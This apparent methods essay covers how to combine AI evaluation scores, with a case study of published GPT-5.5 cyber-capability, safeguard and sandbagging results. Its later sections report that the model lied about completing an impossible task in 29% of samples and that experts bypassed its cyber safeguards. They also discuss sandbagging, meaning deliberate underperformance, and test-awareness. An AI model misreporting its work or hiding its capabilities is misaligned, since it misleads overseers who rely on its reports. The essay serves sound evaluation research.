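An ordinary percentage score follows classical test theory, in which ability is the average score and every item counts equally. Under the two-parameter model, items with high discrimination count for more. Suppose a test has 20 tasks of difficulty 0, ten with a discrimination of 2 and ten with a discrimination of 0.5. Model M solves 8 of the first ten and 4 of the second, while model N solves 4 of the first ten and 8 of the second. Both score 60%, but their best-fitting abilities are 0.57 for M and −0.05 for N.

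Other theories replace the single ability with a list of skills that a model has or lacks. Suppose some hacking tasks require only finding a flaw, while others also require writing code to exploit it. M can find flaws but can't write the code, so it solves 90% of the first kind, missing the rest through occasional slips, and 10% of the second, through lucky guesses. On an even mix it scores 50%. A single ability score would make M look mediocre at hacking, although it is very good at finding flaws and would become far more dangerous if somebody supplied the missing skill.

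Jo and Wilson also point out that these theories, which psychologists developed for people, treat errors as random once ability is known. An AI model's errors often shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings or the surrounding context. Jo and Wilson don't think any theory is best for every purpose, so they ask evaluators to state and justify their choice.

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a capability by a family of tasks together with a rule for summarising the results. A model that makes errors 5% of the time in one setting and 30% in another has a worst-case error rate of 30% and an equal-weight average of 17.5%. Under this definition, the two figures measure different capabilities of the same model, so an evaluator who reported one would not be contradicting an evaluator who reported the other.

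### Units and trade-offs in a composite index

The designer of a composite index has to decide whether the scores' units are comparable (commensurability) and whether a good score may offset a bad one (compensability), but doesn't need a theory of what produces the scores.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, go some way towards comparable units by rating the demands of test questions on 18 capabilities, from working memory to understanding other minds, at levels from 0 to 5. Most adults could meet a level 1 demand, while only a small minority could meet a level 5 demand. Level 4 therefore means a high demand by human standards on any of the capabilities, though this doesn't make the capabilities equally important. Percentages of hacking tasks and of office sessions have no such common reference.

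Even when scores are in comparable units, whoever combines them has to decide separately whether a high score on one capability can offset a low score on another (compensability). Suppose a job needs level 3 in both memory and planning. A system with level 5 in memory and level 1 in planning can't do the job, but it has the same equally weighted average as a system with level 3 in both, which can. Prunty and colleagues, who weight capabilities by importance to a task, acknowledge that their suitability scores don't test whether a system meets a required level. They recommend using the scores to choose what to try in a pilot.

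The policy on M allows no compensation, since its threshold applies to the ceiling alone.

### The formula on a dashboard for EU risk categories

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, present a public index whose users can set the trade-off themselves. The research group EuroSafeAI hosts it. The categories come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but no EU body produced the index. It covers 18 models and draws on 19 safety benchmarks. The formula is

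$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^w,$$

where $s$ is the model's safety score, $c$ is its general capability according to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and $w$ is a weight from 0 to 1 that the user sets with a slider. At $w=0$ only safety counts. At $w=1$ only capability counts, and a more capable model scores worse.

Take two invented models. X is very safe and very capable, with $s=90$ and $c=80$, while Y has $s=60$ and $c=40$.

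| Weight on capability, $w$ | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 77 | 60 |
| 0.27 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 42 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 60 |

Y's score is always 60, because $s$ and $100-c$ are both 60. The models tie when $90^{1-w} \times 20^w = 60$, which gives

$$w = \frac{\ln(90/60)}{\ln(90/20)} \approx 0.27.$$

X ranks first below that weight and Y ranks first above it. More testing of X and Y would not show which weight is right, because the choice depends on how much extra capability should count against a model.

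The tie also depends on the units of $c$. If the publisher rescaled the capability index by halving every model's value, X and Y would tie at a weight of 0.58 instead. A user with the slider at 0.4 would then see X overtake Y, although neither model had changed. Rescaling $s$ in the same way would not change the ranking, because it would multiply both scores by the same factor. The units of $c$ matter because the formula subtracts $c$ from 100, which treats 100 as a natural limit on capability.

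For any weight between 0 and 1, the formula lets lower capability make up for lower safety. At a weight of 0.27, X's score would stay the same if its safety fell from 90 to 81 and its capability fell from 80 to about 73. Anyone choosing a weight should check whether a few such trade-offs are acceptable.

Scores for different risks also compensate for one another inside $s$. In the dashboard's provider view, xAI and Z.ai have almost identical overall scores, 59.6 and 59.3. Yet xAI scores 71.2 for cyber offence and 41.4 for harmful manipulation, while Z.ai scores 61.1 and 48.1. A reader concerned about only one of those risks would not treat the two companies as equal.

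The dashboard also has a worst-case setting, which keeps only a model's lowest score among several versions of each test item. Models score 14 to 37 points lower under it, but part of that drop could be chance. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of five versions would pass all five only 59% of the time, a drop of 31 points even though it is no weaker on any one version. This downward bias is the reverse of the bias from picking the highest of several capability scores, and repeated runs of each version would show how large it is.

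### What an openly declared index can do

The dashboard's formula can still be legitimate. A regulator might decide that more capable models deserve stricter treatment, publish a weight of 0.3 and rank models accordingly. A critic of that ranking would have to argue that the weight is a bad one, not just that safety and capability are different properties. University degrees likewise combine marks for exams and coursework, which test different things.

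An index can also be justified by what it predicts. An insurer might find that some combination of capability, safety and number of users forecasts claims better than any of them alone, without believing that the three measure one thing. The Epoch scale predicts METR's time horizons, which is some reason to trust it whether or not it measures a single ability.

Reynolds is warier of using a single number, at least to rate how well a benchmark result carries over to other cases, because one rating would hide which uses the evidence supports and which it counts against. Publishing the formula only partly prevents this. In Emmerson and colleagues' survey of 21 people who had explored the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only 10 said they understood what it does not represent.

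The checks depend on what the number is for:

| Use | Checks |
|---|---|
| Estimating one ability | Enough shared models or tasks link the tests. One dimension predicts held-out results about as well as several. Tasks keep the same relative difficulty across developers and harnesses. |
| Expressing a policy preference | Whoever is responsible publishes the weights before seeing the scores and accepts the exchanges they imply. The decision survives reasonable changes of weights and units. A separate limit covers any risk that nothing should offset. |
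| Predicting an outcome | The outcome has a clear definition. The index predicts it for models that played no part in choosing the weights, and does so better than the best single score. Someone repeats the check as models and users change. |

The 31.4% average of the five reports on M has already been ruled out as an estimate of one ability, and it is no better suited to the other two uses. Nobody has tested whether it predicts any outcome. As a policy preference, its equal weights imply that a rise in unrequested hacking attempts from 1% to 11% of work sessions would be fully offset by a fall in M's Report C score from 68% to 58%. An official is unlikely to choose that trade-off deliberately.

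## The published reports on GPT-5.5, sorted and combined

The reports on GPT-5.5 are a good test of the whole procedure because five outside groups examined the model in different ways, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) contains the company's own results and summarises tests by AISI, Irregular, Apollo Research, SecureBio and CAISI (the American testing centre's earlier name). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added newer figures in May.

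METR seems not to have published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, and it warns that it may skip some releases. It is better to leave METR's entry blank than to interpolate between its estimates of about 6 hours for GPT-5.4 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the result would be a guess from a trend.

### Filling in the form

GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 in a setting that uses parallel computing, and OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's. Substituting one for the other is risky when a score is near a threshold. On a test of unwritten laboratory know-how, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' consensus score of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* covers a separate model, whose scores don't belong in the table.

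The table covers hacking, cyber safeguards and sandbagging. AISI ran The Last Ones, the expert tasks and the safeguard test. Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking challenges, and Apollo ran the sandbagging test. The other two tests are OpenAI's. "Not given" marks a detail missing from both OpenAI's card and AISI's May post.

| Test | Estimand | Version and safeguards | Harness and budget | Result | Sample | 95% interval |
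|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ranges | Share of scenarios completed at least once in 16 attempts | Not given | Not given | 93% | 15 scenarios | 68–99.8% |
| The Last Ones | Chance of completing all 32 steps in one attempt | Launch build or one with fewer refusals, which not given | Harness not given, 100 million tokens | 30% | 10 attempts | 7–65% |
| Expert tasks, one attempt | Average chance of solving a task | As above | Harness not given, 50 million tokens | 67% | Probably 21 tasks | 51–83% |
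| Expert tasks, five attempts | Share of tasks solved at least once | As above | As above | 90% | Probably 21 tasks | 70–99% |
| CyScenarioBench, one attempt | Average chance of solving a challenge | Not given | Not given | 26% | 11 challenges, attempts not given | Not given |
| CyScenarioBench, any attempt | Share of challenges solved at least once | Not given | Not given | 64% | 11 challenges | 31–89% |
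| VulnLMP | Whether the model can build a complete exploit for hardened real software | Not given | Research harness, multi-day runs, tokens not given | No success | Not given | None |
| Safeguard test | Whether experts can get round the cyber safeguards | Safeguards that OpenAI later changed | Six hours of expert work | Yes | Queries not given | None |
| Sandbagging test | Share of correct answers when the model has a reason to do badly | Representative of the final model, safeguards not given | Not given | 99.6% | Not given | Not given |
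| Sandbagging test | Share of samples with clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test | As above | Not given | 52%, against 0% in the comparison | Not given | Not given |

Five weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI recommended that evaluators disclose the reasoning setting, harness, safeguards and token budget of every test. OpenAI's own entry for the cyber ranges includes none of these. McFadyen and colleagues describe AISI's usual protocol for The Last Ones, but GPT-5.5 is not among the models they cover.

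A reader can sometimes recover a missing detail. OpenAI's card gives AISI's five-attempt score as 90.5% ± 12.9 without the number of tasks. Nineteen successes in 21 tasks make 90.5%, and

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.905 \times 0.095}{20}} \approx 12.9\%.$$

GPT-5.4's score of 71.4% ± 19.8 also fits 15 successes in 21. The published interval for GPT-5.5 extends above 100%, so the table uses an exact binomial interval, as it does for the other counts.

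### Three counts for one range

The three results best suited to averaging all come from one evaluator, AISI. OpenAI's card reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's figure as 2 of 10, and AISI itself reported 3 of 10 in May.

The one-attempt score on expert tasks also changed, from 66.7% in the card to 71.4% in Digital Watch's account. With 21 tasks and five attempts at each, those scores would be 70 and 75 successes out of 105. The change is small compared with an interval of ±15.9 points, but it affects the ranking. The card placed GPT-5.5 second on this measure, while Digital Watch puts it ahead of Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

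None of these reports explains the changes. AISI might have made new attempts, rescored old ones or received a newer build. A newer build could change the results, since a newer build of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range, which no model had solved before.

If the three counts come from separate sets of attempts by the same build, they can be added, which gives 6 of 30, or 20% (95% interval 8% to 39%). If the later counts include the earlier attempts, adding them counts some attempts twice, and the right figure is 3 of 10, or 30% (95% interval 7% to 65%). The agreement between the counts doesn't show which is true, because both explanations would produce similar numbers.

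The one-sided 95% lower bound hardly depends on the answer. It is 8.7% from 3 of 10 and 9.1% from 6 of 30. Anyone who chose the 3 of 10 because it was the highest of three results should correct for that, which lowers the bound to about 6%. AISI could answer the question in one sentence. Until it does, no results in the table can be averaged with confidence, and results from different evaluators can't be averaged at all.

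### OpenAI's 93% and AISI's 30%

Both figures concern attacks on mock networks, and their average is 62%. But OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if GPT-5.5 completes it once in 16 attempts, while AISI reports the success rate per attempt. AISI's range, The Last Ones, would very probably count as a pass under OpenAI's rule. A model with a 30% chance of completing it per attempt would do so at least once in 16 independent attempts 99.7% of the time, and even a model with a 10% chance would do so 81% of the time.

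The conversion doesn't work in the other direction. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of OpenAI's 15 scenarios, with 240 attempts across all 15. If it succeeded only once in each of the 14, its success rate per attempt was 14 in 240, or 6%. If it succeeded on every attempt at those 14, the rate was 93%. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing the 240 outcomes, but the two scores would still describe different tasks. OpenAI's set includes short exercises in gaining extra privileges, whereas The Last Ones is a single 32-step attack. The scores should be reported separately, each as a lower bound for its own tasks.

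GPT-5.5 might still be able to pass the one scenario it failed. Sixteen failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt. GPT-5.4 failed a firewall scenario that the older GPT-5.3-Codex and the newer GPT-5.5 both passed.

OpenAI also ran its cyber ranges with and without compaction (condensing the earlier part of a long session). The score with compaction is higher and is the one to use, since any attacker can also use compaction. The card doesn't state which kind of harness produced the 93%.

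AISI's two scores for expert tasks, 67% and 90%, are for attackers who get one attempt and five attempts, respectively. If GPT-5.5 had a two-thirds chance of solving each task on each attempt, it would solve 99.6% of them within five attempts. But it failed two of the 21 tasks on every attempt, which suggests that some tasks are much harder for it than the average. On AISI's six longest tasks, GPT-5.5 always solved five with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and without the cap it always solved all six. The uncapped result is the better bound, but with six tasks it shows only that GPT-5.5 can solve at least 61% of similar ones.

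### Scores that happen to match

Irregular's and AISI's success rates for GPT-5.5 are close but best not pooled, because they measure different things. Irregular's 26% per attempt is an average over 11 CyScenarioBench challenges, while AISI's 30% is the rate on a single network, The Last Ones.

Two government evaluators have published scores that match even more closely. GPT-5.5 scored 71% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, according to a forum user, ollin, who quotes a table from CAISI's later report on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI's newer figure for its expert tasks is 71.4%. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the two sets under those conditions, but another model might not, and the sets may test different skills.

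That report also places models on a latent scale, where CAISI says every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, which gives GPT-5.5 about 4.2 times the odds. Opus 4.6 scored 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so if the tasks are equally hard, the scale predicts 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI measured 71%, and for hacking that measured score is the one to use. All these CAISI figures except the 200-point rule are second-hand and should be checked against CAISI's own report before anyone relies on them.

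A third match is in the improvement over GPT-5.4, counting tasks solved at least once:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 20 points |
| AISI's expert tasks | 15 of 21 | 19 of 21 | 19 points |
| CyScenarioBench | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 | 18 points |

The estimate of a 19-point gain is less precise than it looks, because the gains behind it come from three, four and two tasks. The formula for bridging experiments gives the first gain a standard error of 10 points, and the other two have standard errors of at least 9 and 12. Gains with standard errors this large would agree to within two points only by luck.

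The three tests all support a weaker claim, that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking than GPT-5.4. CAISI's pre-release tests also support it, although the experts who probed the model by hand saw only a marginal increase over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Using Apollo's results to interpret a failure

OpenAI's argument that GPT-5.5 is below its Critical threshold for hacking depends on the model's failure to produce a complete working exploit in VulnLMP, where it worked for days on widely used, well-protected software and found credible memory flaws. A model that was deliberately underperforming could also have failed, so Apollo's sandbagging test is relevant to this argument.

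GPT-5.5 answered 99.6% of questions correctly in the hardest version of that test, where it had an incentive to score below 50%. The 52% of samples with clear signs that it suspected an alignment test make that result less reassuring, but the two figures together allow a useful calculation. Errors made up 0.4% of all samples. Even if every error fell among the 48% without clear signs of suspicion, GPT-5.5 still answered at least

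$$1 - \frac{0.4}{48} \approx 99.2\%$$

of those correctly. Its good performance was therefore not limited to samples in which it voiced suspicion. It might still have suspected a test without writing so, and answering questions is a long way from days of searching for software flaws.

None of this changes VulnLMP's result or should be averaged with it. Apollo's test makes it somewhat more likely that the failure was genuine, but is irrelevant to the tasks that GPT-5.5 solved.

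Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who accepted the model's own reports of success could badly overestimate its capabilities. In VulnLMP, OpenAI required evidence confirmed by its own checking software.

Apollo Research's 29% shouldn't be averaged with OpenAI's estimate that serious misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of samples based on its staff's coding sessions, because Apollo set up a situation designed to elicit a lie, while OpenAI sampled ordinary work. Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models.

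### Safeguards and the missing link

AISI's experts found a way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final ones because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked every verified serious bypass from its other outside testers.

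Averaging these results as 100% and 0% would imply that the safeguards fail half the time, which isn't true of any version of GPT-5.5. The later result shows that OpenAI had fixed known bypasses, but it doesn't cancel AISI's earlier success, which shows that experts could find a new bypass in six hours.

A chain is the right way to join the safeguard results to the hacking results. An attacker who uses the public product to carry out something like The Last Ones has to get round the safeguards and then complete the attack:

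$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{bypass}) \times P(\text{completion} \mid \text{bypass}).$$

For the safeguards that AISI tested, the first factor was close to 1 for experts who had six hours. For the final safeguards it is unknown, so even if the second factor is exactly 30%, the product could be anything from 0% to 30%. Another safeguard test would narrow that range, but more attempts at The Last Ones would not. The testers should also report which access route they tested, because safeguards can differ between routes. OpenAI updated the card a day after publication to add information about safeguards in the API, the service that software developers use.

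### A report for a decision-maker

An official deciding what protections GPT-5.5 needs could use the following report. It applies OpenAI's thresholds, under which OpenAI already treats the model as High for hacking.

| Question | Evidence and 95% interval | Direction of error | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it take over a small, undefended network from inside? | 30% of attempts, 7–65%, if AISI's May count stands alone | Too low for larger budgets, too high for defended networks | High |
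| How many expert hacking tasks can it solve in five attempts? | 90%, 70–99% | Too low, since scores were still rising at 50 million tokens | High |
| How many of OpenAI's range scenarios can it complete in 16 attempts? | 93%, 68–99.8% | Too low if the harness lacked compaction | High |
| How often does it solve a long CyScenarioBench challenge? | 26% of attempts, no interval | Probably too low, budget unknown | High |
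| Can it break into hardened real software without help? | No success, no interval | Too low if a better harness would succeed | Critical |
| Do the final safeguards stop an expert? | Unverified, and an earlier version did not | Unknown | Sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI requires at High |
| Does it hide what it can do? | 99.6% correct despite an incentive to fail, no interval | Too reassuring if it behaved well because it suspected a test | None, but it affects trust in the failures |

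Each line also needs a note on whom it applies to. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends stating which actor an evaluator has in mind, what that actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which obstacles remain. For the first line, the actor already has access to the network and can pay for 100 million tokens. The model supplies about 20 hours of expert work. The main remaining obstacle is active defence, which the simulated network lacked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

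### When one threshold decides

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. When either ability would be enough for serious harm, a model that meets one condition qualifies even if it does poorly on the other.

Ruling out Critical therefore requires evidence on both parts. VulnLMP tests the first directly. For the second, OpenAI cites GPT-5.5's limited performance at finding and exploiting new flaws. That inference is reasonable because a hardened target has few known weaknesses to exploit, but it uses the same evidence for both parts. A range with hardened targets and active defenders would test the second part more directly.

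A single result can also settle a decision that requires several conditions at once. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from a model at High. Since GPT-5.5 is at High for hacking, inadequate safeguards should be enough to stop or restrict its release, however well it does in Apollo's tests.

The same reasoning applies across kinds of harm. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High for biology and chemistry and below High for AI self-improvement, and the lower rating doesn't make the High one less serious. The biology results are also mixed. GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on virology troubleshooting but fell below the experts' consensus score on questions about published lab protocols. SecureBio found that it exceeded all expert scores on tests of knowledge, but its frequent refusals limited what SecureBio could learn from one of the practical tests. Averaging these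 results would put the model at roughly expert level and hide where it is strongest.

Some thresholds are meant only to prompt further investigation. OpenAI had planned to look more closely if GPT-5.5's score on general biochemistry rose by 30 points over GPT-5.4's, but it rose by 1.35 points.

Separate thresholds raise the risk of false alarms. If a model is just below six independent thresholds and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it above, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. The Bonferroni correction lowers that to about 5% but makes real dangers easier to miss. For a threshold based on an event, such as a complete working exploit, checking the transcript is better than applying the correction, because a model is unlikely to produce such an event by luck.

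### Signs of a bad pooled score

Suppose someone publishes a "GPT-5.5 hacking score" of 71%, the equal-weight average of 93% on OpenAI's ranges, 90% on AISI's expert tasks and 30% on The Last Ones. A reader could spot several problems without knowing much about hacking:

- The weights have no stated meaning. A third of the score comes from a single simulated network, and the publisher doesn't explain whether that reflects how often attackers face such networks, how much harm they could do there, or only how many results were available.
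- The interval is narrower than the disagreement. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of 60% to 82%, which contains none of the three scores.
- The inputs mix safeguard settings. If the publisher added OpenAI's final red-teaming result as a fourth score of 0%, because no verified serious bypass got through, the average would fall to 53% without any change in what the model can do.
- A redundant test moves the result. Listing AISI's earlier counts of 1 and 2 in 10 beside its count of 3 in 10 lowers the original 71% to 49%, although all three counts come from the same range and may even share attempts.
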